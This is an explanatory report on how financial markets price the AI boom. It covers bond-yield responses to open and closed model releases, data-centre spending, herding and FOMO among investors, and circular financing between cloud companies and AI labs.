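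None of this explains why yields did not rise around the 13 releases that pushed the forecast back. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that those releases were not entirely bad news. The probability that Metaculus forecasters gave to human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

Some large investors already use these ideas. PIMCO, which manages bond funds and so has a financial interest in the answer, argues that AI may lower interest rates over the medium term even if it eventually speeds up growth. Its reasons are that people may save more out of caution and that government finances may improve.

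### Different reactions to open and closed models

The models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, so customers can use them only through the company that made them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds models with open weights, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. It covers 24 closed and 23 open models released between late 2022 and 2025.

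Yields on 30-year Treasuries were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower 15 trading days after the release of a closed model, and 0.11 to 0.15 points higher after the release of an open one. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the average change was close to zero. The increase is less certain than the decline, because its p-values were between 4% and 8%, compared with 1% or less for the decline.

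This makes the large belief changes in Andrews and Farboodi's simple model less plausible. If open releases raise yields about as much as closed releases lower them, expectations of growth and catastrophe may have changed little overall after three years of AI news.

Investors may expect closed models to bring their owners high profits, and open models to let many firms build their own products. Those firms may need to borrow, and more borrowing would raise interest rates. But the study did not measure borrowing, and open releases might have coincided with other news that raised yields.

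Björkegren found no meaningful differences by a model's performance, its distance from the best available model or, for open models, whether a Chinese lab had made it. The results also differed little by whether the Metaculus date had moved earlier or later, which is hard to reconcile with the pattern Andrews and Farboodi found. The studies use different sets of releases. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results after adding Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open models, but Björkegren's sample contains many more open releases. With so few events, the results can depend heavily on which models count as major.

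### What the spending on data centres implies

Executives at large technology companies also act on forecasts of AI, and commit far more money than most bond traders do. Wachter and Wachter calculate that productivity in the AI sector must have risen 2.7-fold to justify the five largest spenders' capital expenditure.

They assume that a firm should own equipment in proportion to how productive it is, so that if productivity doubles, the firm should own twice as much. They treat the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022 as just enough to replace worn-out equipment. If a quarter of it wears out each year, the companies owned equipment worth $620 billion. Between 2024 and 2027 they will have spent $2,452 billion, part of which is a forecast. This money has to replace a quarter of the old equipment in the first year, pay for the expansion, and then replace a quarter of the larger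 stock in each of the next three years. If x is the increase in productivity:

620 × [0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25x] = 2,452
x ≈ 2.7

The answer depends partly on future spending. If the companies spend only as much in 2027 as in 2026, x falls to about 2.4. If much of the 2022 spending was unrelated to AI, the original stock of AI equipment was smaller, so x is larger.

A 2.7-fold increase in the AI sector's output at first adds only about 5% to GDP, because the sector produces about 3% of output in the model. Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance.

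| Further jumps by 2030 | Chance | AI sector's share of output | Added GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5.4% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 19.7% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58.2% |

Only the first row follows from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chance because it represents maximum uncertainty about whether a jump will happen, and because it produces a range of results similar to the forecasts of people in the industry. Capital expenditure therefore does not imply an even chance of adding about 20% to GDP.

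Even the lowest result in the table, in the first row, is far above most official forecasts. KfW (2026), a German state-owned development bank, lists a US Congressional Budget Office estimate that AI will raise GDP by 1.0% by 2036. The first row shows a gain more than five times as large, six years sooner.

Wachter and Wachter use the stock market to infer a 4% yearly chance of another jump after 2030. They take a required return of about 8%, subtract the market's dividend yield of 1.06%, and conclude that investors expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year in the long run. This probably overstates the growth, because the dividend yield leaves out the large amount of cash that companies return through share buybacks. They also attribute all of the growth to AI.

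### Are the executives right?

The method assumes that firms invest rationally, so that each additional dollar of spending at least earns back its cost. If so, outsiders can infer what managers believe from what they buy. Wachter and Wachter note that this identifies the productivity gain managers think has occurred, which may differ from the true one. The same reasoning would have implied a huge rise in productivity in the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers soon needed.

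Competition could also lead firms to build more than they jointly need. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied increase in productivity ranges from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle. The result therefore does not come from one company alone, but all five may have misjudged demand. Wachter and Wachter write that if the boom fails to materialise, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". Executives may also be too cautious, in which case the true gain would be larger.

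### Do the bond and investment evidence agree?

Much of the apparent gap between the forecasts implied by bond yields and by capital expenditure comes from comparing yields with the extreme case of 30% growth. If growth returns to normal after 2030 and γ is 1, the three outcomes in the table above would together add only about 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year real yield. The actual yield rose by 1.1 points between the end of 2022 and May 2026. AI may have caused little of that increase, but yields at this level are compatible with a large AI boom.

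Wachter and Wachter reach a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model. Even after the AI sector dominates the economy in the model and expected growth reaches about 7% a year, the safe real interest rate is only about half a percentage point higher than without AI. Uncertainty about when the next jump will come makes people save more, which offsets most of the effect of faster growth on that rate. The extra return that investors require on shares rises more, by about 3 percentage points.

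The two kinds of evidence conflict over how yields respond to news. In Wachter and Wachter's model, better prospects for AI always raise the safe rate, at least slightly. But Treasury yields fell around the closed-model releases that most encouraged forecasters. Healthier government finances could explain part of the fall, since Wachter and Wachter estimate that they could lower Treasury yields by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points in the long run. But in their model, a single representative household receives all the gains from AI and buys all the bonds. If the gains go mainly to shareholders while other people buy bonds to protect themselves, yields can fall even if executives are right to expect a boom.

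## Why do investors crowd into the same AI bets?

Investors may buy the same thing because they are responding to the same facts. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and anyone who knew this had a reason to want its shares, whatever other people were doing. Economists call it herding only when an investor copies others' choices and would have decided differently without seeing them.

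In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) use the term "spurious herding" for investors who act alike because they have similar information and face similar decisions. If interest rates suddenly rise, for example, many funds sell shares at once without imitating anyone. Spurious herding is efficient, but real herding can lead a whole group into a mistake. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that it may be impossible to tell the two apart in market data, because trading records do not include investors' motives.

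At least four motives could make investors follow each other into AI.

| Motive | What the investor thinks | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from others | They may know something I don't | Investors overrule their own research after seeing who else has invested |
| Career concerns | Nobody will blame me if we are all wrong | Managers with less secure jobs stay closer to the crowd |
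| Fear of missing out (FOMO) | I can't afford to have missed this one | Funds accept worse odds on a famous deal than on an obscure one |
| Riding a rise | It costs too much, but it will go higher | Investors who privately think the price is too high buy anyway |

### Learning from other investors' choices

An investor who sees a respected firm buy a stake in a start-up may reasonably conclude that the firm has found something good. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that a long line of people who reason sensibly in this way can all make the same mistake. In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has some private information and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. Anyone who finds adopting and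 rejecting equally attractive tosses a coin.

Suppose each investor's own research is right 60% of the time, and the start-up is in fact a good investment. Investor A follows their own research. Investor B can work out from A's choice what A's research found. If B's research agrees, B makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two findings cancel out and B tosses a coin.

Both invest: 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 48%
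Both decline: 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 28%
They choose differently: 24%

If A and B both invest, investor C should invest too, even if C's research is unfavourable. C's finding cancels out A's, and B's choice is still mild evidence in favour of the start-up. Investor D knows that C would have invested whatever C's research showed, so D learns nothing from C's choice and is in the same position as C was, as is everyone after D. This is an informational cascade, in which people follow earlier choices regardless of their own information. If A and B both decline, everyone after them declines too. If one invests and the other declines, their choices cancel out and C is in the same position as A was.

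Every fresh start has the same odds, so the share of cascades that end on the wrong choice is

0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28) = 37%

An investor who hasn't seen anyone else's choice is wrong 40% of the time, so a hundred investors in a cascade do barely better than one investor alone. If the hundred shared their research and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time. More accurate research helps, but even when each investor's research is right 80% of the time, 14% of cascades are wrong. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that ten investors decide without starting one is less than 0.1%.

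A cascade depends on the research of so few people that a little news can end it. The choices of A and B imply a 63% chance that the start-up is good, and this figure stays the same however many others join. Suppose someone then publishes an unfavourable report that is only as reliable as one investor's research. The chance falls to 53%, or to 43% for an investor whose own research is also unfavourable. That investor declines to invest, and later investors can again learn from each other's choices.

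Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) apply similar reasoning to booms in new technologies that end in economic downturns. Investors in their model can mistake heavy investment by others for evidence that the technology is good.

### Why a changing price makes cascades less likely

The model assumes that everyone pays the same price. Bikhchandani and Sharma consider this a poor description of share markets, where early purchases push the price up. Suppose a stake pays $1 if the start-up is good and nothing otherwise, and costs 50 cents at first. If purchases by A and B raise the price to 63 cents, C will buy only if C's research is favourable, because the stake is then worth 72 cents to C, compared with 53 cents if the research is unfavourable. Others can again infer what C's research found from whether C buys, so no cascade starts.

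Cascades should therefore be more common in venture capital than in public markets. In a typical funding round, a lead investor negotiates the price and other investors decide whether to join on those terms. Cascades can also form in listed shares, however. Romano, in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, reviews models in which this can happen despite the information that prices carry.

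Some venture firms deliberately learn from each other's choices. Several firms that Hellmann and colleagues interviewed use scoring systems that rate founders higher if they have backing from highly regarded investors. One firm ignores the founders' characteristics and judges a start-up by the past record of its earlier investors. It invests by algorithm and never leads a round. This may work well for a single firm, as long as the earlier investors did their own research. If most firms did the same, investors could learn little about a start-up from a long list of backers.

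### Being wrong in company

Fund managers invest other people's money, and their careers depend on appearing skilled. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that this can lead managers to imitate others and ignore their own information. In their model, skilled managers receive useful information and unskilled ones receive noise, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is skilled. Skilled managers tend to see the same information, so when they are wrong, they are often wrong together. Two managers who make the same mistake may therefore both be skilled but unlucky.

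Suppose half of all managers are skilled. The skilled ones always reach the same view, which is right 80% of the time, while the unskilled ones guess and are right half the time. Clients see the choices of two managers and later learn whether each was right. They then estimate the chance that the second manager is skilled.

| Second manager | Turned out right | Turned out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
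| Disagreed with the first | 53% | 13% |

A wrong choice lowers the second manager's reputation rating by only 4 percentage points if the first manager made the same choice, but by 37 points if the second manager was wrong alone. Being right alone hardly raises the rating, because two skilled managers would have agreed. A second manager whose research contradicts the first manager's choice has an even chance of being right, so dissenting leads to an average rating of 33%. Copying the first manager leads to about 56% if clients think the choice was honest. If clients realise that the second manager would have copied the first in any case, they learn nothing from the choice and the rating stays at 50%, still much better than 33%.

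Scharfstein and Stein believed that this kind of herding occurs only if skilled managers tend to make the same mistakes. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this holds only in a special case. Even when managers' errors are independent, the first manager's decision to invest makes the investment look better. A second manager who disagrees may then expect to be proved wrong and look unskilled. Ottaviani and Sørensen also showed that managers may herd to protect their reputations in cases where people investing their own money would not.

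The careers of stock analysts fit this theory. Inexperienced analysts are more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making inaccurate forecasts. They are also more likely to lose their jobs after making forecasts far from the consensus, even when those forecasts are no less accurate than others. Inexperienced analysts also stay closer to the consensus than experienced ones do.

Career worries do not easily explain how younger fund managers behaved in the dot-com boom. In *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, Greenwood and Nagel found that around the peak, funds run by younger managers held more technology shares, relative to the benchmarks for their investing style, than funds run by older managers. Only the younger managers chased trends in these shares. If they had mainly been worried about their careers, they should have stayed close to their benchmarks. They may have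 bought more because they had never lived through a crash, or because they compared themselves with other young managers.

### The fear of missing out

Venture investors remember the companies they turned down. In 1999 Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google, a stake worth $4 billion when it sold in 2005. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) recounts that David Cowan, a partner at the rival firm Bessemer, could have met Google's founders when they were renting his friend's garage. Cowan reportedly asked how to leave the house without going near the garage. Bessemer also declined to invest in Intel, Apple, FedEx, eBay and PayPal.

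Paying for a small chance of an enormous gain is not in itself FOMO, since the expected value already includes the gain. FOMO adds the regret or penalty of having skipped a winner. Take a fund that can invest $10 million in a popular AI start-up. It has an 8% chance of making a profit of $90 million and will otherwise lose its money:

0.08 × 90 − 0.92 × 10 = −$2 million

The fund should decline. But its partners also have to persuade pension funds and endowments to invest in their next fund. If the partners missed a famous success, these investors would ask why, and the partners consider that as bad as losing $50 million. The investors would easily forgive a failure that many respected firms shared, so the partners consider that embarrassment only as bad as losing $1 million.

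The penalties are different for an obscure start-up with the same odds. Few people would notice if the fund missed it, so the partners put the cost of missing it at $5 million. If they invest and it fails, they have nobody to share the blame with, so they put the cost of the embarrassment at $10 million.

| Result including penalties, $ million | Start-up succeeds (8%) | Start-up fails (92%) | Average |
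|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in the popular start-up | +90 | −11 | −2.9 |
| Decline the popular start-up | −50 | 0 | −4.0 |
| Invest in the obscure start-up | +90 | −20 | −11.2 |
| Decline the obscure start-up | −5 | 0 | −0.4 |

The partners invest in the popular start-up even though they expect to lose money, and decline the obscure one. If they considered only the money, they would want at least a 10% chance of success from either. With the penalties, they accept 7.3% from the popular start-up but require 17.4% from the obscure one. This kind of FOMO shifts the fund's money toward the deals that everyone else is talking about, without making the fund bolder in general.

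No one knows how large the penalties for missing a winner really are, and venture capital partners may overestimate them. Bessemer lists the winners it missed on its website and is still a prominent firm.

### Why hyperscalers keep building

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, described a similar imbalance in July 2024, when he told analysts that the risk of investing too little in AI was far greater than the risk of investing too much. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) reports that in November 2026 technology companies still regarded having enough computing capacity as essential to staying competitive.

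Some of this building is defensive, so a cloud company's best choice depends on what its competitors do. Suppose two cloud companies face the same choice of whether to build more data centres. The table gives one company's yearly profit.

| Profit, $ billion a year | Competitor builds | Competitor holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | 4 | 15 |
| Company holds back | −5 | 10 |

Each company earns more by building, whatever its competitor does, so both build and each earns $4 billion, although each would earn $10 billion if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company has misjudged AI or copied the other out of ignorance, and both would build even if they agreed that the industry was building too much.

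Subhani instead describes the situation as a game of chicken, where the worst result comes when nobody gives way, so a company that is sure its competitor will build should hold back. Pressure from investors could turn the earlier game into chicken. If both companies build, and their borrowing costs then rise by $10 billion a year each, they will each lose $6 billion. A company that expects its competitor to build would then do slightly better by holding back and losing $5 billion.

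Investors pushed back against heavy spending in October 2026, when Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13% after it reported quarterly capital expenditure of $51.4 billion and free cash flow of −$9 billion. Analysts still expected spending across the industry to stay high, because demand for computing power exceeded supply. Revenue at Google's cloud business had doubled, which is a good reason to build more regardless of what competitors do, so the spending alone is not enough to tell how much of it is defensive.

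### Buying what one thinks is overpriced

Some investors believe a price is too high and buy anyway, hoping to sell before it falls. Standard economic theory suggests this can't last. If everyone knew a price would collapse in December, they would sell in November. That selling would lower the price in November, so they would sell in October instead, and so on back to the present, and the bubble would never start.

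*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains how a bubble can survive even when professional investors recognise it. In the paper's model, enthusiastic buyers push the price further and further above what the business can justify. The professionals notice this one after another, and none knows whether they were among the first or the last. No single investor is large enough to burst the bubble, so it lasts until enough of them have sold. Investors make the most money by selling just before the crash, because they miss much of the rise if they sell early and lose all their gains from it if they wait too long.

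Suppose the price is rising by 5% a month, and a crash would cut it by 30%. If p is the chance of a crash in the next month, holding on is worthwhile when

5% × (1 − p) > 30% × p

which is true if p is below about 14%. An investor can therefore be sure that the shares are overpriced, see a one-in-eight chance of a crash within a month, and still sensibly keep them. As the overpricing grows, a crash becomes more costly. Once it would halve the price, the investor should leave if the monthly risk is above 9%. Because the professionals noticed the overpricing at different times, they also plan to sell at different times, and the bubble can keep growing after all of them know about it.

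In this model, news can cause a crash larger than its content justifies. Investors all see the news at once and know that the others have seen it, so it gives them a common time to sell. A sudden fall in the price can have the same effect.

Both riding the dot-com bubble and staying out of it were dangerous for fund managers. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund for the investor George Soros, knew that technology shares were overvalued but expected them to keep rising for longer. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses, explaining, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." The hedge fund Tiger refused to buy such shares and closed because its returns couldn't keep up. When clients withdraw money from cautious funds, managers also have a career reason to ride a bubble.

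### Hedge funds in the dot-com boom

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, tested whether such behaviour was common. They collected the quarterly share holdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000, and defined technology shares as shares in the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. When the market peaked in March 2000, the managers had 31% of their share portfolios in these shares, compared with 21% for the market as a whole.

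The funds raised their proportion of technology shares from 16% to 29% in the third quarter of 1999, and these shares then nearly doubled by February. The filings omit short positions, which might have offset the purchases, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked whether the funds' returns rose with technology shares, and found that they did.

The managers also tended to reduce their holdings of a given technology company before its price collapsed. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings earned about 4.5% a quarter more than similar shares, but copying their other holdings gave no such advantage. This suggests that many of them understood the boom and were trying to time it. They might instead have been unusually good at judging technology companies, but then it is odd that they held so many whose prices were about to collapse. The sample is small, since these managers held only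 about 0.3% of the value of all American shares, and Brunnermeier and Nagel call their analysis mainly descriptive.

*Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011), a later study that covers more investors, reports that institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did between 1997 and March 2000, and that hedge funds were the most aggressive buyers. When prices began to fall, institutions sold heavily while individuals sped up their buying. This is what one would expect if professionals had been waiting for a signal to sell.

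Venture investors can't easily do this, because they usually have to keep their shares until the company is sold or listed. This motive is more plausible for people who trade listed AI shares or buy into a private company shortly before its listing.

### What happens to start-ups funded in hot markets

If investors crowd into deals for bad reasons, companies funded during booms should do worse. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed 12,285 American start-ups from their first early-stage funding, between 1985 and 2004, until 2010. They measured how hot the market was by counting the other start-ups that received their first funding in the same quarter.

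Start-ups funded in busy quarters failed more often. At the 25th percentile of activity, 20% of them went bankrupt, compared with 35% at the 75th percentile. But those that went public were worth about $54 million more on the day they listed, against a median of $151 million. They also obtained more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Investors in hot markets seem to have taken bigger risks, since poor choices alone would have produced more failures and smaller successes.

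Booms may attract inexperienced investors who choose poorly, while veterans find the best companies. To account for this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each investor's own deals in hot and quiet markets. The same investors had more failures in hot markets. The experienced ones also had larger successes in those markets, but there was no clear evidence that the less experienced ones did.

Another possibility is that hot markets happen when many risky but promising technologies appear. To separate the effect of money from that of opportunity, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf predicted venture investment from the sums that leveraged buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, largely with borrowed money. Pension funds and endowments tend to give money to buyout and venture funds at the same time, so the two kinds of fundraising rise together.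 But buyout fundraising should have little to do with how risky new start-up ideas are up to two years later. The venture investment it predicted was still followed by more failures and larger successes, which suggests that plentiful money itself changes what investors fund. When money is plentiful, investors may back stranger ideas because they expect start-ups to be able to raise their next round.

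Start-ups funded in quiet periods were more likely to go public. The study did not calculate investors' returns, which depend on the price they paid, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only experienced investors made money from the riskier deals.

The present boom may also differ from the hot times Rhodes-Kropf described to MIT Sloan, when investors fund more radical ideas in addition to everything they would have funded anyway. In 2026, most of the extra money went into very large rounds. Another large investment in a well-known AI lab is less clearly an experiment than a first investment in an unusual start-up.

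### What recent evidence can identify

Crowding in private markets is clearest in how quickly investors return to the same companies. *The AI boom is driving valuations sky-high almost overnight* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that Anthropic's valuation tripled within months, from $61.5 billion in March 2025. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, saw its valuation rise from $2.6 billion at the end of 2024 to $29.3 billion after two more rounds. Reflection AI, Abridge, Harmonic and several others also raised money at least twice in 2025.

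Quick funding rounds fit several explanations for crowding. Garfinkle notes that they often mean a company is growing fast, so investors may all be responding to the same good results. Quick rounds also leave little time for new research, so investors may rely on who else has invested. A partner who fears missing a winner will also hurry to invest.

Less time spent on checks is equally ambiguous evidence of herding. Hellmann and colleagues found that slower firms were missing deals, but also that AI tools had sped up the work of checking a company. A firm that now decides in one week rather than three may have read the same documents. To identify herding, a researcher would need to know which checks the firm skipped and whether it skipped them because another investor had already committed.

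High valuations for companies with little revenue don't prove herding either. Tom Biegala of the venture firm Bison Ventures told Garfinkle that investors sometimes assume every new developer of AI models will look like OpenAI or Anthropic, and pay for the chance that it will. One such investment can be reasonable, but the prices also have to make sense together. If 40 start-ups are each worth $20 billion because they might become the next OpenAI, together they are worth $800 billion. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in early 2026, so roughly one of the 40 has to match it for their investors to break even. If investors expect fewer winners than that, they have overpaid as a group. We can't tell from this calculation whether they copied each other, feared missing out or were independently too optimistic.

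In public markets, investors call a trade crowded when many funds hold the same position. Surveys can show that fund managers know a trade is crowded, but not why they stay in it. A manager might stay because the shares look cheap, because clients would object to missing the gains, or because the price seems likely to rise a little further. Asking the same managers whether they think the shares are overvalued would help separate these motives. Those who say yes and still hold more than their benchmark probably expect the price to keep rising for a while, while those who hold about the same as the benchmark may just be protecting their careers.

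Venture firms could test more directly why they follow other investors. Each partner could write down a start-up's chance of success before learning who else was investing, and again afterwards. If the second estimate is higher, the partner has learned from others' choices. If the second estimate is still too low to justify the price but the partner votes to invest anyway, FOMO or concern for reputation is a more likely reason.

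## Do investors' forecasts help bring about what they predict?

Investors who crowd into AI change the outcome they are trying to forecast. A higher valuation lets an AI lab raise more money for computing power, which can help it become the company its investors predicted. Doubt can also be self-fulfilling, because it leaves a lab with less money to spend.

### How a forecast can finance its own success

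The loop has four steps:

1. Investors become more optimistic about a lab, which lowers its cost of capital. To raise $10 billion, the lab has to sell 20% of itself if investors value it at $50 billion after the round, but only 10% if they value it at $100 billion.
2. The lab buys chips with the money, or rents them from a cloud company that buys them.
3. The extra computing power lets the lab train stronger models and serve more customers.
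4. Stronger models and higher revenue support the original forecast, so investors raise it again.

Lenders can start the same loop. A company that borrows $10 billion for chips and repays it in five equal annual instalments pays about $2.4 billion a year at 6% interest and $2.8 billion at 12%, so more projects look worth building at the lower rate.

Pessimistic forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. When investors lower their forecasts for an AI lab, it can afford fewer chips, its models improve more slowly, and its weaker results seem to confirm the lower forecasts. This decline can happen faster than the upswing because a data centre takes years to build, but a company can stop ordering chips at once. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that about two-thirds of its $41 billion of quarterly capital expenditure went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. Amy Hood,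 its chief financial officer, told analysts that Microsoft would slow these purchases if demand changed, which would protect the company but reduce chipmakers' sales.

Debt makes the reverse loop more dangerous. A neocloud that borrows $8 billion to buy $10 billion of chips loses its own $2 billion if the chips fall in value by 20%, and will then struggle to borrow more. On the July call, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "all of us" were reading a book about 1873, when the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough bonds to finance the Northern Pacific Railway. Construction stopped for years.

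### More computing power does not guarantee a profit

Optimistic forecasts can raise a lab's revenue and still turn out to be too high. Suppose a lab would bring in $20 billion in revenue next year with the computers it already has. Investors put in one dollar for every dollar of revenue they forecast, and each dollar the lab spends on computing adds 50 cents to next year's revenue.

| Forecast revenue, $ billion | Money raised | Actual revenue |
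|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 |

The $40 billion forecast comes true partly because investors believe it. If they believe the $60 billion forecast instead, revenue rises to only $50 billion. Each extra $10 billion of forecast adds just $5 billion of revenue, so investors' belief alone doesn't make a forecast come true.

Profit is even harder to bring about. If several labs raise the same amount and buy the same chips, competition may push down the prices they charge until each dollar spent on chips adds only 15 cents of revenue a year, or 75 cents over five years. Investors would have been right that their money would produce more computing power and stronger models, but they would lose a quarter of it even before electricity costs.

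Money cannot always buy more computing power quickly. When factories are already at full capacity, extra money mostly raises prices. Microsoft's spending in the June quarter partly reflected higher component prices. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that the head of Vertiv, which supplies data centres with power and cooling equipment, thinks construction is limited by the availability of power, permits and skilled workers.

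### One dollar as investment, backlog and revenue

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then buys from it. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 in a lab, and the lab agrees to spend that dollar on the cloud company's computers. Providing the computing costs the cloud company 60 cents.

| Step | Change in the cloud company's cash | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| It invests in the lab | −$1.00 | A stake worth $1.00 |
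| The lab signs the contract | none | $1.00 of backlog |
| The lab uses the computers and pays | +$1.00 | $1.00 of revenue, and the backlog returns to zero |
| The cloud company pays its costs | −$0.60 | $0.40 of profit |

The cloud company has reported a profit of 40 cents, but it has 60 cents less cash than when it started. It is 40 cents better off if its stake in the lab is worth $1, but it has lost 60 cents if the lab fails.

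Analysts can overestimate demand if they treat a cloud company's investment in an AI lab, the resulting backlog and the revenue as three separate signs of confidence in AI, because all three come from one decision by the cloud company. This can happen without anyone breaking accounting rules. The deal may also be sensible, since the lab gets computing power it needs and the supplier shares in the lab's success.

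### How much Microsoft depends on OpenAI

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is the best documented of this kind. Microsoft holds a stake of about 27% and had paid in $11.7 billion of a promised $13 billion by the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of a quarterly filing. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026).

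In January 2026, Microsoft reported that its commercial backlog had more than doubled in a year to $625 billion. OpenAI's commitments made up about 45% of that, or roughly $281 billion, while the rest of the backlog grew by 28%. OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in early 2026 would have covered less than half of what it had promised to spend with Microsoft.

OpenAI's share has probably fallen since then. The backlog grew from $368 billion in June 2025 to $678 billion in June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*, and Hood said it grew 25% excluding OpenAI. Other customers therefore accounted for at most $460 billion (1.25 × $368 billion) of the June 2026 backlog, which leaves at least $218 billion, or 32%, for OpenAI. OpenAI's share is higher if it already had orders outstanding in June 2025. By September the total was almost unchanged at $677 billion, according to Microsoft's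 *FY27 Q1* release.

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion between July and September 2026, about 11% of its total revenue (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). That was more than it earned from Xbox or from search and advertising. At the end of September, OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion, up from $6 billion in June. This is about two months of sales to OpenAI at the latest rate, so the debt alone is not a sign that OpenAI is having trouble paying.

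Most of the money that OpenAI pays Microsoft must have come from OpenAI's customers and from investors other than Microsoft. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in its 2026 fiscal year and $10 billion in the next quarter, together almost three times what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by the end of 2025. The bigger danger for Microsoft is therefore that the other investors stop funding OpenAI before its customers pay enough to cover its bills.

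Long contracts do not remove this danger, because the customers still have to be able to pay. Hood told analysts in January that Microsoft had already sold the use of many of its new AI chips for most of their useful life, so it faced little risk of owning outdated chips that nobody wanted.

Estimates of Microsoft's dependence on AI developers such as OpenAI vary widely because they measure different things. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an outside analysis that covers only Microsoft's AI revenue. Microsoft emphasises that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue came from customers other than developers of the most advanced models. Both figures could be right, since cloud revenue also includes long-established products such as online versions of Office.

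### Other suppliers that invest in their customers

Microsoft also owns part of Anthropic, which has agreed to buy computing power from Azure. In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft recorded a gain of $3.2 billion on this stake. Mainly because of this gain, one-off items added a net 27 cents to Microsoft's earnings per share of $4.74. A higher valuation for Anthropic can therefore raise Microsoft's reported profit before Anthropic has paid for most of the computing power it ordered.

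Anthropic's listing had a similar circular element, because Google and Microsoft both bought shares and both sell computing power to Anthropic.

In October the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of shares in their customer Meta. KSL's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* reports that this added to concern about circular flows of capital. But $5 billion would pay for only about two weeks of Meta's capital expenditure, which was $34.9 billion in the third quarter.

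### Paying for data centres with other people's money

Some large technology companies now spend more than their operations bring in. Meta's free cash flow was −$2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. It was the first negative figure in more than ten years, and Meta had promised to spend about $825 billion more, mostly on data centres and computing.

Five days after reporting these results, Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. About $60 billion would come from a new class of non-voting shares, according to *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026).

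Meta will receive little of the $95 billion at first. According to IANS's *Meta outlines $95 billion AI financing plan* (2026), $22.5 billion would come from forward sales, in which Meta gets paid only when the agreements settle later. The $60 billion programme would begin in 2027 at the earliest, and Meta had not yet signed an agreement for it. The remaining $12.5 billion would come from preferred shares that will convert into ordinary ones. Meta had $82 billion in cash and securities, roughly as much as its long-term debt, so it was raising money well before it ran out.

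Other companies are raising money too. Alphabet increased its share offerings to $84.75 billion earlier in 2026, and its free cash flow then became more negative in the third quarter. SpaceX arranged for an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo to buy chips and lease them to it for about $40 billion, excluding interest. Even Microsoft, which still had positive free cash flow, raised $25 billion by selling bonds in late October, according to *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026).

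Leases make this dependence on outside money harder to see. In July Microsoft began to assume that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15. As a result, it will classify more future data-centre leases as operating leases, which it does not count as capital expenditure. The change lowered its capital expenditure forecast for 2026 to about $175 billion, although its investment plans had not changed.

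The same loss of confidence affects companies very differently. Ma reports that borrowing costs have soared for neoclouds and other AI companies with weaker finances, and that they may have to cut back. The market strategist Ed Yardeni, however, expects the hyperscalers to keep their access to finance. He also thinks that scarcer capital could prolong the boom because companies would overbuild less, which would mean that a mild reversal of the loop could prevent a severe one.

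### Forecasts by people who are raising money

Many forecasts about AI come from people who need investors' money or earn fees from raising it. For example, Anthropic's bankers used its revenue projection for 2028 to help set a price for the company. The listing then raised money for the computing power Anthropic needs to meet that projection. A lab in this position has a reason to make optimistic forecasts, even if its executives believe their figures.

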